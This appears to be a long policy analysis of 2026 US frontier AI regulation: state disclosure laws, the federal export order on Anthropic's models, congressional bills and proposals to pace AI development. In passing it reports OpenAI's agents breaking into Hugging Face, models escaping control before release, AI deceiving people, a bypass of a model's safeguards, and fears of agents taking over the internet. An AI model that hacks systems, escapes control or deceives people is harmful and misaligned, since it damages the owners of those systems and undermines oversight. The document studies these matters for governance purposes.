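Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. It copies most of the duties in California's law and also requires third-party audits, which neither of the other two laws does.

| Law | Introduced | Outcome | In force | Main test for coverage | Incident reports | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | 72 hours | Required |
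| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; strictest duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | As SB 53 | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | Enacted 2026 | Audit duties still to begin in July 2026 | As SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | Required |

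The states acted fairly quickly. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature and applied three months later, whereas the EU took 52 months from its proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models. SB 53 took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release, but California had no bill for the first 14 of those months and spent another 12 replacing the bill that was vetoed.

The third prediction, that late rules meet entrenched interests, fits these laws well. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, alleges that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. In one instance traced by CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York's legislators removed the same requirement from RAISE after fierce opposition. A Brookings analysis found that much of SB 53 codifies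 practices the major companies already claim to follow.

### Why start with disclosure?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the modest start in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that compulsory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that prescribes a particular test may become obsolete when developers find a better one. If the law instead requires a company to describe and follow its current safety practice, the company has to update the description when the practice changes, and legislators don't need to amend the law.

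In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give a second reason, in response to the Collingridge dilemma. SB 53 should produce evidence about the risks, which legislators can then use to write better rules. On this view, disclosure is provisional and succeeds only if somebody later acts on what it reveals.

California has required disclosure before. Its 2002 data breach law, the first in the country, required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. The law didn't prescribe any security technology, and by 2018 every state had a version of it. The economists Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that such laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. A disclosure law can therefore last for decades and do some good, but the effect was small. People who received a breach notice could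 also cancel their cards, while someone who reads that a new model is good at designing viruses has no similar remedy.

Critics argue that disclosure requirements prevent nothing, which is nearly true of SB 53. A company can lawfully release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release and it describes the tests honestly. The law restrains companies only through embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and the possibility of stricter rules later.

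### The first year of SB 53

Some companies have disclosed very little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, describes the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI as "barebones", with only cursory and general accounts of how it reduces risk. Yet Musk has often warned that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. Bullock approves of the law's light touch but sees no realistic way for California to make xAI's framework as detailed as those of its competitors. The law requires a framework to cover certain topics but sets no minimum quality for that coverage.

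The law also did not cover the most important incident of its first year. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it has much the same gap as the EU's definition. Wiener told Pho's paper that Newsom should have kept the original bill, SB 1047. The record supports him on this point, because SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

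SB 53 does better than the EU's Act on models that developers keep for themselves, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California already receives assessments of the risks from internal use, but the public can't see them, and the law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. The emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027. Secrecy is reasonable for a report that explains how to attack a computer system, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the assessments are any more informative than xAI's framework. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share the confidential reports it will receive with other states, over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

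California's politicians reacted to new evidence, as defenders of disclosure had hoped. But the Hugging Face attack became public because OpenAI announced it, not because of the reporting duty in SB 53.

### The report of November 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare stronger rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The resulting expert report came out two months later. Its four advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies the design of legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

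The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, instead of letting each write its own. Independent testers would check a model throughout its training, development and use. Developers would have to report more incidents and maintain a proven method of shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

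Using evidence up to June 2026, CSIS concluded that compulsory shutdown powers had lost support because none of the newer state bills included them, but five months later they were back in the governor's plans. The governor's report does not change the law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) says that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. A cap on self-improvement would also need a definition that still makes sense when AI already writes most of a developer's code, and the definition would need updating.

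### Yearly reviews

Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The review costs little and keeps elected politicians in charge, but legislators can ignore a recommendation, as Congress did when the Copyright Office criticised the takedown rules in 2020. An amendment in California would also not update the New York and Illinois statutes, which copied its definition.

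States will soon need to revisit the compute threshold. No model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden's order adopted that number in 2023. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will exempt most of their developers from the heavier duties. It would also exempt a company that raises billions from investors and trains a leading model before selling anything, because that company has no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, based on research spending, would cover such a company.

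### Expiry dates, or no statute at all

A legislature can also set a law to expire on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, favour this because statutes are "sticky" and survive after the reasons for them have gone, because companies build their operations around them and some come to depend on them. With an expiry date, supporters of the law have to show that it works. Dickinson and Frazier also recommend a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until the government has the experts and tests to enforce it, and a compulsory review of whether the law reduced the harm it was aimed at.

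A law with an expiry date can lapse even when it has broad support. A 2015 federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because its renewal was caught up in a budget deadlock in Congress. A safety duty for frontier developers could lapse in the same way, perhaps just as they were about to release a stronger model. Renewal can also become routine. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act to expire after four years, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. With a sunrise clause, a government hostile to the law can instead prevent it from ever starting by refusing to hire the experts.

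Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will do the patient work these devices need. They conclude that the best policy may often be to pass no new statute and let courts apply the common law, as Dickinson also argues in *Law Proofing the Future*. For example, if a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, a judge can ask the usual questions about the company's fault without a law on chatbots. If a new risk did need legislation, they would accept a narrow, temporary law. They prefer slow courts to a mistake that legislators cannot easily undo.

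"Slow Law and Fast Technology" warns that sticky rules spread, and there is some support for this, since New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill have all adopted the 10^26 figure. But California shows less sign of being stuck than the paper warned, as its governor was preparing to strengthen SB 53 within nine months of its taking effect. The common law, which the paper prefers, suits some harms better than others. A person defamed by a chatbot knows about it and can sue. The owners of a hacked system may not know that an AI agent was responsible unless the developer tells them, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe can't help the people who died. Disclosure laws would make the common law more useful by giving injured people some of the facts they need to bring a case.

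### Agency rules after *Loper Bright*

Bullock thinks the state laws most lack agency rulemaking, which can keep a law current without a new statute. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define those phrases for AI. New York's financial regulator has some rulemaking power under RAISE, but Bullock doubts it can supervise software companies in California as thoroughly as a federal department could.

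Federal agencies have lost some of their freedom to interpret old statutes broadly. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

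The Federal Communications Commission reclassified broadband several times under a 1996 statute, usually when the presidency changed parties. In 2024 it returned to the classification that let it forbid providers to block or slow websites. In January 2025 a federal appeals court cited *Loper Bright* and ruled that the commission had misread the statute. Companies gained a more stable rule, since the next president's appointees could not simply reverse it, but the agency lost a way to adapt an old law without Congress.

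A legislature can still give an agency explicit power to define a term or set a standard, and judges will then mainly check that the agency stayed within that power. The FTC's authority to add new identifiers to the children's privacy rules is one example. A federal AI law would therefore need to specify what its agency may update, so legislators would have to foresee which parts will need updating. *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts treat state agencies. The simpler problem in California and Illinois is that their legislatures delegated very little power to agencies.

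### Default rules for missed deadlines

An agency with ample power may still do nothing. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh 2026), Karen Kornbluh, who writes on technology policy, suggests a remedy from environmental law. A statute can include default rules that apply automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, after losing patience with the Environmental Protection Agency. It set deadlines for the agency to specify how companies must treat each type of waste before burying it. Companies could not bury any waste that still had no standard by the final deadline in May 1990.

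The default worked because almost nobody wanted it. Chemical companies might otherwise have delayed the rules with objections, but they needed the agency to finish so that they could keep using landfills. The agency issued the last large set of standards, which covered hundreds of wastes, on time. But it had rushed, and in 1992 an appeals court threw out part of that set because it let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly.

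A statute could bar developers from releasing frontier models above a stated level of capability if an agency has not published a testing standard by a certain date. The ban would last until the agency published one, so developers would press it to finish. A default like this has to be unpleasant for whoever is best placed to cause delay. The ban would give companies a reason to cooperate, but a president or governor who wanted to stop AI development could impose it by telling the agency to do nothing. The default rule would also become outdated if legislators wrote it around a fixed compute threshold.

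### Auditors with a government licence

A government that can't hire enough experts may license private firms to do the checking. Hadfield has long argued for a version of this, in which the government sets the results it wants and approves private regulators, who compete to find the best way to achieve them. A private auditor can pay higher salaries than a state agency and change its tests in a week, without public comment or a vote. In 2026 California passed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Kornbluh says that under the November report, state-licensed auditors would oversee the largest developers continuously.

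The main danger is that auditors will please whoever pays them. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects audit firms to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, restrained only by the uncertain threat of lawsuits. Licensing auditors helps if the state is willing to revoke licences, but officials would have to know enough about AI to recognise a bad audit, so they need their own experts.

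There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. Judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring factory pollution, and far fewer people can do it. But a state that licenses AI auditors could copy the arrangement by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

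## US federal action on frontier models in 2026

None of the three state laws lets an official take a dangerous model off the market. In June 2026 the federal government in effect took Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, off the market with a letter from the Commerce Secretary and no new legislation. Members of Congress wrote at least six drafts and bills on frontier models that year, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December. This fits the fourth prediction, that executive branches act sooner than legislatures and with less scrutiny.

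### From the Mythos announcement to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at hacking. Until then, as Bullock recounts, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security and dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws. After the announcement, senior officials considered requiring government approval before a frontier model could be released, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

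President Trump took a milder approach on 2 June, less than nine weeks after the announcement, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the order as a voluntary framework for developers and federal agencies to assess a model's national security risks, and notes that it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, leads the testing of models' hacking abilities.

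### The export control on Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, nonetheless ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied in every country, including to foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. According to press reports, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would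 exploit the models.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access even though the licence requirement did not cover them, much as Yahoo's American customers had after the French court order.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require one company to get a licence for particular exports without first publishing a rule. It had used such letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China. The new letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a department regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries.

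Applying these powers to an AI model was novel, according to Mayer Brown. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter identified no such item. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also concluded that remote use of software was not an export as long as nobody transferred the underlying code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but the department had never used such a worry to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

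Anthropic received very little formal process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. A government official told Reuters that senior technical staff from Anthropic had met Commerce Department officials, so the company had some chance to argue its case informally. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary public comment requirement and from the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

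On 26 June, after 14 days, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said this allowed it to provide the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. The withdrawal gave the customer most of what it had sued for, so a court may not decide whether such a letter is lawful until the department sends another.

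The episode supports the theory that governments can intervene in frontier AI at a few points. Officials cut off every user by writing to one company, Anthropic. The letter also restricted Anthropic's internal work, because its foreign researchers needed a licence to use the models. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers such internal work. But such an order would not have worked on a Chinese open-weight model.

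The episode is much weaker evidence that officials will use such a power well. Organisations defending critical infrastructure had to wait two weeks for a tool that could find weaknesses in their own systems. Bullock objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for AI, but does not say whether the order was wise, since that depends on how serious the flaw in the safeguards was. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

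### Voluntary review after the Fable order

The June letter also made voluntary review less voluntary in practice. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and would first release them only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. It called this a short-term step while it helped the administration develop the review framework under the June order and "a repeatable process for future model releases". No law required the company to agree, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline.

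By December, that review looked a lot like compulsory licensing, which the order of 2 June had ruled out. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But developers had no statute setting the criteria, no deadline for the decision and no right of appeal.

The administration next asked for promises about how companies manage safety. On 29 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met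 the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Hiring auditors within 93 days of the accord would be quick, but they have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when auditors were reporting false pollution readings.

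| Action | Date in 2026 | Time from trigger | Legal force | Process for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on voluntary review | 2 June | Under nine weeks from the Mythos announcement | Binds federal agencies | Free to decline |
| Export licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 June | Date of the warning not public; 10 days from the order | Binding at once | No formal hearing; informal talks |
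| Exemption for some users of Mythos 5 | 26 June | 14 days from the licence letter | Partly lifted the requirement | Informal talks |
| Withdrawal of the licence requirement | 30 June | 18 days from the licence letter | Ended the requirement | Informal talks |
| Accord with six companies | 29 September | About ten weeks from news of the Hugging Face attack | Voluntary | Free to decline |
| Deadlines for the accord | 3 December | 65 days from the accord | Voluntary | Agreed at a meeting |

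A voluntary pledge can have legal consequences because the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and investigators can compare a public pledge with what the company did. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making such pledges and to check that each pledge matches what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

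### Congress from June to October

On 4 June, two days after the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. The 269-page text is a discussion draft, published for comment before a bill is formally introduced (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan had agreed to work on it because of Mythos. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that neither sponsor had a leadership role on the House committee that would handle the bill.

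Under the draft, large developers would publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. Private firms licensed by CAISI, called independent verification organisations, would audit the plans. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's backers argued that these firms had the expertise to tell whether a company's safety practices worked. The draft also covered many other subjects, including a voluntary federal testing programme and disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed up to then, but found it unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor judged its precautions inadequate.

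On 23 July, 49 days after the draft, the sponsors introduced its core as a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, without the sections on jobs, education and research. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report serious incidents, while heavier duties would depend on revenue and spending on AI development. A loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it, instead of the draft's 15 days. This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's law and may fall outside the EU's definition.

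The July bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. The company would get a fast hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, Anthropic might have had a hearing, although the administration could have argued that its export order was about foreign espionage rather than catastrophic risk.

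The bill's supporters also cited the pacing problem. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, as saying that AI moves too fast for any law to keep up. Freedman wants competing verifiers who are accountable for results, instead of detailed rules fixed in statute. Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, was more encouraging about Congress, saying in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that comments from researchers and civil society groups on the June draft had produced a better bill.

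Legislators disagreed about which department should have the emergency power. On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's cosponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September.

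Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by the middle of September. Three senators were negotiating the one most likely to pass: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they disagreed about how far it should go.

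The negotiators had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms that Reuters obtained. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The main dispute was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

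*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. The six companies signed the White House accord the same day. The Senate negotiators had outlined a duty of care, a power to block releases and a right of appeal within weeks. Disagreement held them up, much as it had held up earlier Congresses over privacy and old email.

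Companies also tried to influence the text. In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. This fits the third prediction, that late rules meet entrenched interests, even though Anthropic was asking for legislation. The company had supported a statutory blocking power in June, but it also had a commercial reason to want that power narrow.

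### How preemption shrank

Republicans first asked for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in return for any federal rules. In 2025 Obernolte had supported a moratorium on state AI laws that would have put almost nothing in their place. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself override those laws, because only a federal statute, or an agency acting under one, can do that. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

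The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought courts would probably apply this phrase to more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. No earlier preemption law had used it, so no precedent limited its meaning. The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of those three laws. The negotiators' September draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but none of the December texts overrides stronger state laws.

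Supporters of preemption want companies to face one set of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, calls a regulatory patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating. Conflicting state rules could become a problem, but the three existing frontier laws are still very similar.

Preemption could also widen the gap between law and technology. State laws contain the only binding American duties written specifically for frontier developers. If an override took effect before its federal replacement, developers would have no such duties at all. The July bill risked a similar gap because it did not make the override depend on the federal duties. A court could have struck down the duties and left the override in force. Bullock suggested a reasonable compromise in which federal law would override only the kinds of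 state duty it replaced.

### The three texts of December

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

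All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the year's earlier texts.

| Text | Who tests or audits | Who can block a model | Licence needed to release | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | No clear power | No | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
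| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors and verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | No | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | In dispute | Government, subject to a court challenge | Not in the reported terms | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | No | Leaves stronger laws in force |
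| MONITOR Act, December | Private verifiers | Government, by refusing approval | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in force |
| FRONTIER Act, December revision | Private verifiers | Government | No | Leaves stronger laws in force |

The difference between blocking a model and refusing it a licence matters most when officials are slow. Under the SAFE draft, models must meet federal safety standards, but a company does not need formal permission for each release, so the Commerce Secretary has to step in to stop one. Under the MONITOR Act, a company must wait for approval, however long that takes.

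Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three. Under it, government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would be liable when a model harmed outsiders through actions nobody intended, so the owners of a website hacked by a model would have a clearer claim. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

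The SAFE draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would not apply for 18 months. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of task leading models can manage would grow about 18-fold in that period. Any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE Act and the president signed it that day, most duties would not begin until July 2028, 27 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Democrats will control the new Congress, which improves the bill's chances, but President Trump can still veto it.

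Some delay is hard to avoid, because the regulator would have to hire evaluators and write standards before companies could follow them. Starting the emergency power first is a sensible response. But until testing starts, the Secretary would have to rely largely on a developer's disclosures, or a competitor's warning, to decide whether a model was dangerous.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

Most of these proposals depend on CAISI or a successor in the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has tested models under voluntary agreements, the first of which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year, moved CAISI out of the government's standards institute and let it write binding rules. The FRONTIER Act of July provided no money for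 its new regulator.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE draft's approach, at least while there are so few developers. Reviews would also have to be quick, because open-weight models follow closely behind frontier models.

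Bullock thinks this is a reason to legislate early, even if the first law is imperfect. An agency cannot build technical expertise and regulatory experience in days or months, and may need both suddenly after a disaster. However, a law can't make its administrators care about the subject, and Bullock notes that Lutnick, whose department would run the system, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The June order had already given the lead on hacking tests to the NSA, which has more experience of cyberattacks but discloses much less about its work.

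### The case for voluntary arrangements, and for a statute

The White House has opposed strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June. In its March 2026 legislative framework, it also opposed creating a new federal body to make AI rules. The practical case for voluntary arrangements is that they can start quickly and officials can revise them as models change. Under the December deadlines, six companies should have auditors by the end of the year, long before the SAFE Act could require anything similar. If an agreed control proves useless, the companies and the task force can replace it at their next meeting. Officials also don't have to legally define a dangerous model before they know much about one.

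Critics reply that the companies decide how far such promises go. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for government-set safety standards with mandatory independent audits. They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about models escaping control before release. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation is needed to bind every company, including those that would not volunteer. A signatory can also leave the accord without breaking any AI law, and a future president could drop it.

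The voluntary system is faster for now, but it depends partly on the threat of a binding order. Companies that cooperated after June knew that the government could cut off access to a model overnight. It could do so only because Congress had passed broad export powers in 2018, eight years before officials used them on Fable 5. Congress could give officials a similar emergency power designed for AI, with a hearing and a time limit, before they next need one. Officials could then act as fast as they did in June, and the company would have a way to show that they were wrong.

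## Proposals of 2026 to slow AI development

Disclosure laws, sandboxes and emergency powers try to help governments keep up with AI without slowing it. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, and later the head of one of those companies, proposed slowing the technology itself. In the formula G = 2^(T/d), *T* is the time a law takes and *d* is the time a capability takes to double, so doubling *d* by slowing the industry reduces growth exactly as much as halving *T* by legislating faster. But the waits proposed so far would probably gain only a few months, while their leading supporter wants a year or two.

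### From faster law to slower technology

In June Dario Amodei of Anthropic still wanted mainly to speed up the law. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares American politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei thought even the governments that had begun to act were at least a year behind. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and because it had learned from its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can go badly out of date. Amodei wrote that minor requirements can easily take up 95% of the effort of complying with such a list, while some of the biggest risks are not on it.

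By June he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release. The plan did not directly limit how fast developers could improve their models.

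Anthropic had also suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company really wanted to slow down.

On 28 July the employees published their open letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

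A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested rules that the United States could adopt alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) begins with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which developers could obey by using all their chips to serve customers. Another option would reserve perhaps 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research, so auditors would not need to judge whether it was secretly making models more capable. A different rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

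Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

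Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first called for one, because researchers could have done little with the time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so looking for such faults in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these faults, and he argued that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because a delay is most useful after a technology has revealed its problems and before they become too large to fix.

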